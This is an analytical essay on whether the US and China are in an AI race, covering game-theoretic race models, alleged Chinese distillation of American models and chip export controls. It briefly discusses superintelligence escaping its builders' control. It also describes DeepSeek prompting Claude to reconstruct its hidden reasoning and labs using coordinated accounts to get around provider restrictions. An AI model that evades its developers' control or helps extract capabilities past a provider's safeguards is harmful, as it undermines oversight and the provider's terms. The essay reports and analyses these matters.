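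Politicians in both parties frame AI as a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes President Biden's farewell address, in which he insisted that America, not China, must lead. It also quotes a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell both wanted to beat China. Altman, a witness at that hearing, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", but sixteen months later he backed Amodei's call to slow down.

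Companies have promoted the framing too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* finds it in their newspaper advertisements, white papers and testimony to Congress. In an essay against AI safety regulation, Marc Andreessen of a16z wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Companies that want light regulation benefit if Congress believes this, but that doesn't make it false.

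### Competition, a finish line and a lasting prize

The word "race" combines three claims: that countries compete over AI, that one of them will eventually win, and that the winner will dominate the others for a long time. Hardly anyone disputes the first claim, but the other two need their own arguments, and how much regulation sets a country back depends on them. If countries compete over AI as they do over cars, a rule that delays a model by six weeks costs roughly six weeks of sales, but if one country can win lasting dominance, the same delay could determine which country wins.

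Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a country would lead in. The United States could have the best model for mathematics while China uses AI in more factories and hospitals. A lead in test scores changes the military balance only if it gives one side something the other cannot counter, such as a cyberattack it cannot detect or recover from. Military drones also require minerals, factories and trained units, which a better model does not supply by itself.

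Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says Chinese projects would risk losing control, and could dominate democracies militarily if they kept it. But he does not explain there how large a lead China would need, or for how long.

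The political scientist Jeffrey Ding goes further and doubts that being first matters much. He argues that a technology with many uses, such as electricity, makes a country powerful when it spreads through the whole economy, which takes decades and depends on ordinary engineers more than on star inventors. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, then a frontier industry, but the United States overtook its rivals by mechanising production across many industries. A small calculation shows how this could work for AI. Suppose one country's AI raises output by 30% wherever people use it, but only a tenth of the economy does. Its rival's AI adds only 20%, but reaches three tenths of the economy:

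leader's gain = 0.30 × 0.10 = 3%

rival's gain = 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%

If Ding is right, rules that make people trust AI enough to use it could strengthen a country even if they slow its best laboratory. His argument is weakest where AI speeds up AI research itself, because a company can use its own models for this immediately, without waiting for hospitals and factories to adopt them. Katzke and Futerman similarly think that a country behind the frontier can stay competitive if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but not if they arrive suddenly.

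### What race talk could do

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the dangers of an actual race from those of talking about one. They fear that either could lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance and make conflict between countries more likely. Talk can have this effect because governments act on what they believe about each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that countries may face a trade-off between safety and progress, particularly if they believe others are not taking comparable precautions.

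Ó hÉigeartaigh later went further, calling the US-China race for global dominance largely "a fiction" in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the strong version of the story comes almost entirely from the West. He thinks the real race to AGI is between companies, most of them American.

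If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China was not racing as of 2025, the usual objection to domestic regulation is about the wrong competitor. American companies would be racing mainly against each other, and American law can slow them all at once. But China's aims are a factual question, and its government could change them. His observation also counts against his earlier warning with Cave about the dangers of race talk. If years of such talk in America had not made China race by 2025, it may be less dangerous than they feared.

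The danger of conflict centres on Taiwan and its chip factories. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Bauschard cites a warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan, or sabotage American AI, if it believed American companies were close to AGI. Amodei regards a large American lead as room for caution, but Beijing could see it as a sign that this was its last chance to act.

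### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions held by advocates of a race make racing a bad idea. For the sake of argument, they accept that the first country to build superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would gain a decisive military advantage. They also accept that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival.

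Katzke and Futerman argue that if Chinese spies can steal the work of an American AI project, China keeps pace and the United States gains no decisive advantage. If they cannot, China faces permanent military inferiority and has a reason to attack American data centres before the project is finished, perhaps with cyber weapons. Katzke and Futerman reject three ways around this problem. China might not realise what was coming, but then the United States would have no need to race. The United States might try to hide the project, but it would be too large to hide. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

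The next danger is losing control of the system. A machine that could defeat every army could also defeat the country that built it. It would also have to improve very quickly to keep other countries from catching up, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Finally, even a system that obeyed its operators would give a handful of people in a company or government overwhelming power over the rest of their country. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this.

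The argument about control is the most convincing, because it follows almost directly from the belief that superintelligence would be decisive. The argument about war assumes more, namely that China's leaders would consider attacking a nuclear power safer than waiting. None of the paper's arguments count against wanting better models than China's for ordinary economic reasons, so Johnson and Babin could accept them all and still oppose regulation.

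Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a government could rationally race despite the danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they do not. If they consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, the American leaders will build it. But an agreement that cut the chance of China building it to below 10% would make restraint the better choice.

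Their name for this situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other also holds back. They illustrate it with these payoffs, with the American one given first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *p* is the probability that China holds back, the United States should do the same when

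10*p* > 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), so *p* > 1/9

In this game, only an 11% chance of Chinese restraint would be enough to justify restraint by the United States. But that threshold depends on the payoff of 2 for a country that races alone. If that payoff were 9, the United States would need to be more than 50% confident that China would hold back. At 10 or above, the United States should race whatever it expects China to do, and above 10 the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

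People who expect superintelligence to bring world dominance will assign a high payoff to winning the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a prize so large that players race no matter how bad the shared catastrophe would be. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that reading and quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who in 2024 called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". The payoff table cannot settle the disagreement, because each side can choose numbers that produce its own answer.

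### How rivalry reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out the standard model of an AI race before either government had an AI strategy. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

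A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a lead *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team has two options:

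- It can accept defeat. The leader then succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team.
- It can win by cutting corners. Because it is less capable, it has to set its safety just below *s* − *d*, so this is worth about *s* − *d*.

The second team accepts defeat as long as the first option is worth at least as much:

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, so *s* ≤ *d*/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or 1 if the lead is larger than *e*. The chance of disaster is whatever is left:

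| Lead | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

In this model, doubling the lead reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the enmity. The model therefore supports both the case for a larger American lead and the case for less hostility.

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a safety rule that binds only the leader, but the same arithmetic applies. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the risk of disaster without a rule is 80%. If the law requires the leader to set its safety at 0.3, the follower wins with a safety level just below 0.1, and the risk rises to about 90%. If the law requires 0.6, the follower still wins, but with a safety level of almost 0.4, and the risk falls to about 60%. So the opponents of regulation are right that such a rule makes the leader lose its lead, and a mild rule also makes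 disaster more likely, but a strict rule makes it less likely because the follower can win without being so reckless.

The paper's surprising result concerns information. The percentages below come from its formulas, for a case in which capabilities vary between 0 and 2:

| Teams | *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
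| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Teams take the fewest risks when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Once they can see that a rival is close, they neglect safety to stay ahead. But if capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capability than for each to know only its own. More teams usually mean more danger, but where capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams neglect safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

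### What later models change

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. In their model the chance that team 1 wins is

e^(*mk*₁) ÷ (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), *k* is capability minus safety, and *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. With an advantage of 0.2, team 1 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 98% of the time if *m* is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public information now turns out to be *less* risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive, because teams that discover they are far apart stop competing so hard. The earlier warning about information therefore depends on something close to a finish line.

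A lead does not always make AI development safer. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, competitors can wait until they understand a technology better or use it early at greater risk. The laggard waits if enmity is moderate or if it is hopelessly behind. But a bitter rival that is only somewhat behind uses the technology early, and the danger falls if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human participants also chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, though they responded to their opponent's earlier choices too. Governments may behave differently from participants in an experiment, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a frustrated China would become more careful as America pulls ahead.

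Newer work mostly confirms the old result about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide a fixed pool of resources. When more companies share the pool, they spend more of it on speed and less on safety. Above a certain number of companies, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

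In other models, rivals can observe and respond to each other, which makes restraint easier to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that choose their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If capability gets ahead of safety, both face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits. They race when that risk is low, but permanent racing is no longer stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, they may race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. In one example, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns only about 1.5% less than it would by racing. This small loss is enough to stop the leader from slowing down first, even though both companies would be better off if they slowed down together.

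Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that runs a powerful model internally for months before releasing it can build a lead without its rival noticing. A rule that delays releases but not research would lengthen that period. Better monitoring does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that when trust is only moderate, faster detection can at first make each company wait for the other to stop, and that when trust is very low, neither stops and disaster is certain.

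The models mentioned so far mostly describe companies, though their results may carry over to countries. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries. In its model, a country that pauses alone is eventually overtaken, but both countries benefit if both pause. However, chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats can move ahead. In the paper's main example, the agreement is worth keeping for just under 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and are not forecasts.

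### Does the rivalry exist whatever people call it?

Defenders of the race framing reply that the critics are arguing about a word. They say that even if nobody called it a race, the United States would still restrict chip sales, China would still subsidise its own chipmakers, and both would still want the military uses of AI.

Much of this is true, and the critics admit it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy. Bauschard thinks it would be reckless for the United States to abandon AI development. But subsidies and chip controls are evidence that the countries compete, not that the first to reach some point in AI development would gain a lasting advantage. The argument that a short delay could be fatal depends on there being such a point. Defenders should argue for it directly, from the way AI speeds up AI research, instead of pointing to the rivalry.

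The reply also assumes that rhetoric has no effect. In the trust dilemma, rhetoric can change *p*, the chance that each side gives to the other's restraint. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, it can change *e*, how much one side minds the other's victory, and the follower's *e* limits the leader's safety. If China is the follower, theLEADER's safety therefore depends on how much China minds an American victory, which depends partly on what Americans say they would do with one. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who takes this seriously has a reason to cut corners on safety. How far such statements have influenced Chinese policy is unknown, and chip controls probably matter more.

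The model also implies that chip controls reduce the risk of disaster only if they increase the American lead by a larger percentage than they increase enmity. If controls widen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity stays at 0.5, the risk falls from 60% to 40%. If they also raise enmity to 0.8, the risk rises to 62.5%. The break-even point is an enmity of 0.75. Nobody can measure either quantity on this scale, but a government that considers only the length of its lead in months ignores the effect of enmity on the risk.

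The calculation also depends on who the second team is. The leading American companies are so close together that the rival most likely to push one of them to neglect safety may be another American company. A domestic safety rule binds both, so neither can get ahead of the other by skimping on safety. Competition from China limits how strict that rule can be only if Chinese companies are close enough to win.

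## How much Chinese models owe to American ones

An American slowdown would hold China back only to the extent that its companies depend on American models. Three unnamed sources in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, disagree about how heavily Chinese companies depend on them. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

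They may disagree less than it seems. Training a weak model on excellent answers leaves it fairly weak, and even a strong model may disappoint without good examples to learn from. If a company needs both a strong model and good examples, nobody can say what percentage of the result came from each. It is more useful to ask how much worse, or how much later, Chinese models would be without American ones.

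### What distillation passes on

Distillation makes a stronger model's answers more probable in the weaker one. For each answer, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −Σ log P(next token | question, answer so far)

P is the probability that the weaker model gives to each token the stronger one wrote. The weaker model can therefore learn whatever is visible in the text, such as the style of an answer, the steps of a worked solution, or the order in which an agent uses its tools. Outsiders usually see only the text, but a company that distils its own model can also copy the probabilities that model gave to each token, which carry more information.

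Training a model on another model's answers can take little text. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers reported using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A February 2026 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan applied the technique to agents. GPT-4o wrote plans for dividing a programming problem among several agents, and a smaller model learned to make such plans. A former Alibaba engineer quoted by AsiaOne said the technique appeals to companies short of chips because one expensive query can be reused many times.

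Reasoning is harder to copy because American developers often hide the steps their models take before answering. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek worked around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. This reconstruction may differ from how Claude reached the answer, but it can still be a good worked example. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Its model would then learn from Claude's judgement without imitating Claude's answers.

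Distillation cannot replace pretraining, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Anthropic attributes about 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies. If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total about 90 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pretrain its V3 model. If they were ten times as long, the share would be 6%. Distillation also doesn't provide the chips needed for pretraining or the software that keeps thousands of them working together. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

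### What Anthropic and others detected

The 44.8 million exchanges come from two disclosures. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and in June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba. The figures below are minimums:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
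| MiniMax | 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |

Anthropic identified the first three companies from internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it, and its timing matched the company's published product plans. Sending tens of thousands of variations on one prompt through hundreds of coordinated accounts also distinguishes such campaigns from ordinary customer use.

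This is good evidence that the companies collected Claude's answers on a large scale, but much weaker evidence of how much the answers improved their models. The companies may have used some answers to test their own products and discarded others. The relay services also mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which makes an exact count difficult. SCSP therefore treats the figures as allegations by a provider. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to their value, since DeepSeek's 150,000 is the smallest total in the table but thirty times what the Shanghai researchers used.

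Other American companies have reported similar activity. Just Security notes that Google documented attempts to extract Gemini's capabilities, and that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. OpenAI has also made accusations, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

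All these companies sell models that compete with Chinese ones. Anthropic has a further reason to stress distillation, because it supports chip controls, and rapid Chinese progress makes them look ineffective. In its February post, Anthropic argues that much of this progress depends on American models and that the controls are therefore still worth having. But some accusers, such as Sacks, want more chip sales. When DeepSeek released R1, Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models.

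Distillation is also common and not in itself illegal, and Chinese researchers describe it openly in their papers. The complaint is about how the companies got the answers. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms, like OpenAI's, restrict using model output to train competitors. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as standard practice. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

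### The September advisory

The American government formally backed the accusations on 8 September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. In November, the Republican chairmen on the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on extracted capabilities, and that American firms were helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models.

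The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak reasoning because a company may go to great lengths to save a few months. They have a better point that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the value of distilled data. The data itself may have cost DeepSeek very little. At ten cents an exchange, the 150,000 exchanges with Claude would come to $15,000. But DeepSeek also avoided having to do the research that made Claude's answers good. The $5.6 million also excludes the experiments that preceded V3's training, so it was never the full cost of developing the model.

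Parts of the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, which may explain some of the confusion but not the dates. The list of models that Moonshot allegedly used includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. These errors are a reason not to rely on the advisory for which American model contributed to which Chinese one, though they do not show that the campaigns never happened.

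The agencies are more careful about Beijing's role, writing that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this does not mean the government ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment.

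If distillation were the main reason for China's progress, the gap between American and Chinese models should have narrowed as the campaigns grew. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, SCSP puts the American lead at about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 in January 2025, soon after the earliest campaigns the agencies describe. By November 2025 the lead had grown to about 9. That seems to count against the official's view, but a company needs time to turn new data into a finished model, and the gap had narrowed again by July 2026. SCSP acknowledges that such scores cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of China's own engineering.

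### The dispute over Kimi K3

The July 2026 figure comes from Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored 158 on the index, against 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The best American score rose from about 142 to 163 in eighteen months, and at that pace a five-point gain takes a little over four months. Moonshot put K3 online on 15 July and was expected to make it public by 27 July, according to The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026).

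Fedasiuk recounts that on 21 July Treasury Secretary Bessent said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. The next day Kratsios made the accusation about Fable, as Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. China's government replied that its AI sector had progressed independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026).

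Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports a more specific answer from Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team. He wrote that Anthropic had released Fable on 1 July and K3 came out on the 15th, so if the accusation were true, Moonshot had researched, distilled, trained and launched a frontier model in about fifteen days. He suggested this was a Guinness record.

Xia is right that Fable cannot have supplied most of K3's ability, because pretraining a model of that standard takes far longer than two weeks. But Moonshot could have added Fable's answers at the end. Suppose it collected a million of them, each 10,000 tokens long, and K3 used 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token:

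6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^10 = 3 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about 3,400 chip-hours on the Nvidia chip used in the earlier cost estimates, at 25% utilisation, or less than four hours on 1,000 chips. Collecting the answers in ten days would take 100,000 exchanges a day. The operators Anthropic linked to Alibaba averaged 640,000 a day between 22 April and 5 June, so the timetable is tight but possible. Moonshot could also have learned from older Claude models, and Xia's dates have no bearing on that.

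The government has alleged much more than it has shown publicly. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) complained that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. The September advisory repeats the claim that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, but its section on the company does not specify how much data or explain how the agencies know it went into training.

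Bessent's watermarks could supply that proof. A developer can slightly favour certain words in its answers to suspicious accounts, then check whether a rival's model also uses them unusually often. If the government published such a test, other researchers could repeat it on K3. A positive result would still need careful interpretation, because the web is full of text written by American models, and a Chinese company that trains on web pages will take in some of it without querying Claude. A watermark sent only to particular accounts would be more convincing.

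### What Chinese companies worked out themselves

The strongest evidence against the official's view is original work that Chinese companies have published. Fedasiuk credits distillation with helping Chinese labs to get reasoning started in their models, but the change in reinforcement learning that made R1 efficient was DeepSeek's own. In its method, the model attempts the same question several times and each attempt receives a score. Training then encourages the attempts that did better than the others:

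advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Older methods usually trained a second large model to estimate how well the first was doing. DeepSeek's method saves compute by omitting the second model. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a simple program can do the scoring, so no American model is needed. Claude's grading would have been most useful for essays and advice, which no such program can score. DeepSeek could therefore have invented an important method and still relied on an American model to apply it more widely.

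Z.AI has also worked on efficiency. On 23 November 2026 it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models with two to three trillion parameters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company can't copy a design improvement from another model's answers, though it might read about it or hire someone who knows how it works.

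Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now also build products on Chinese open models, as Cursor's maker did with Moonshot's. This undermines the view that China only copies, since nobody builds a product on a model that has nothing to offer. But it does not show that the two countries depend on each other equally. Cursor's maker used a model that Moonshot had published, and it could have paid for an American one instead. There is no similar evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic needs Chinese models to advance the frontier.

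### What would settle it

The best test of how much Chinese models depend on American ones is what happens when Chinese companies lose access to them, and by late 2026 American developers had begun to cut off that access. Z.AI planned to release a much larger model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. According to The Business Times, one person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the delay was partly due to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If so, Z.AI had been relying on answers from American models to build its next flagship model.

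This is still only one anonymous account of one delay. GLM-5.5 has roughly three trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind GLM-5.4, and a model that much larger can be late for many reasons. On 19 November the United States also began restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which could also explain any further delay. Access to American models has not really ended either. After OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, it reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta (Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

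Comparing skills would help to separate the causes. The campaigns against Claude concentrated on coding, reasoning and tool use. If distillation matters a great deal, Chinese models should fall behind in those skills after losing access, but much less in, say, general knowledge. A shortage of chips should hurt both. The comparison is imperfect, because companies will assign their own researchers to whatever they can no longer copy, but it would be more informative than a late release.

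A controlled experiment would be better still. Researchers could make three copies of one pretrained model and train the first on distilled answers, the second with the developer's own data and reinforcement learning, and the third on both. Anthropic is unusually well placed to do this because it has records of the questions that the suspected accounts asked and could train an open Chinese model on those exchanges. The result would show how much Moonshot or Alibaba stood to gain from the answers, though not what they actually did with them.

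The same experiment could compare answers from new and old American models, a difference that matters more for a slowdown than the total benefit of distillation. MiniMax's rapid switch to a new Claude suggests that the newest models are the most useful to train on. But the agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K2, released in July 2025, on data from GPT-4o, which was by then more than a year old, and the Meituan researchers were still using GPT-4o in their work on agents in 2026. If training on answers from old models works almost as well as training on answers from new ones, Chinese companies could go on learning from American models long after American companies had slowed down.

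## What chip controls have done to the gap

A Chinese company that can no longer copy American models needs more compute to develop its own, and American export controls are meant to deny it that compute. Since the controls took effect in October 2022, the best Chinese models have almost caught up with the American ones, fallen further behind, and narrowed the gap again. The size of the gap alone is therefore weak evidence of whether the controls work.

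### How the limits work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Anyone selling China a chip above a set performance level needs a licence, which BIS can refuse. The rules also cover chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, because the United States claims authority over foreign products made with American technology.

The rules of 7 October 2022 set limits on a chip's computing speed and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The exchange matters because a training run splits its work among thousands of chips. BIS now calls its measure of computing speed total processing performance, or TPP:

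TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. Nvidia responded by legally selling China the A800 and later the H800, which computed as fast as the originals but had slower links to other chips.

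In October 2023 BIS dropped its limit on the speed of links between chips and added one on performance per square millimetre, so that buyers could not simply combine many small chips. That stopped sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, just under the 2,400 limit for chips of its density. The H20 computes at about 15% of the H100's speed but has faster memory, which matters a great deal when running a finished model for users.

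A chip ban takes effect with the next shipment, but controls on chipmaking tools work more slowly because a factory can go on for years using the machines it already has. The 2022 rules restricted machines for making advanced processors and memory, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own restrictions in 2023. In December 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor.

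### Two years of reversals

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days. It would have divided the world into three groups of countries: close allies with easy access to chips, countries under American arms embargoes with almost none, and a large middle group with quotas. It would also have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open-weight models were exempt.

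After protests from companies and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. But it left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the confusion about which parts still applied.

Policy on the H20 changed even faster. The administration stopped sales in April 2025, then told Nvidia three months later that it could resume them, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from these sales. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

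In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said he would allow sales of the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. This was a larger concession than allowing H20 sales, because the H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the limit set in 2022. In January 2026 BIS began to review applications one by one for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and capped the volume for China at half of what American customers bought. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

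Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing was holding back the chips. American reluctance does not seem to have been the reason, since The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. In August, Beijing began admitting the chips case by case, but companies had to keep most of the chips the US allowed them to buy, apparently up to 100,000 each, outside the mainland (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

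Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

Two days later a new BIS rule restricted the renting of American chips abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other embargoed countries. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s:

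12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) ≈ 758

At 25% utilisation, that many chips would perform 6 × 10^24 operations in a year, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of centres linked to work as one. A Chinese company could presumably still rent smaller amounts of compute in many unconnected data centres, enough to serve customers or run small experiments.

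The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the licence for model weights. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

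Congress is close to going further. In July 2026 Senator Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The text released on 8 December contains all three chip bills that Amodei supports. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the House could vote on it within days. These are the main measures and their status on that date:

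| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of October 2022 and October 2023 | Require licences for fast chips and chipmaking tools | In force |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Licences for chips worldwide and for closed model weights | Never enforced, mostly repealed in November 2026 |
| H20 and H200 licences | Allow sales to approved Chinese buyers | Still available, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
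| Remote-access rule | Covers foreign data centres with Chinese customers | In force since 19 November 2026 |
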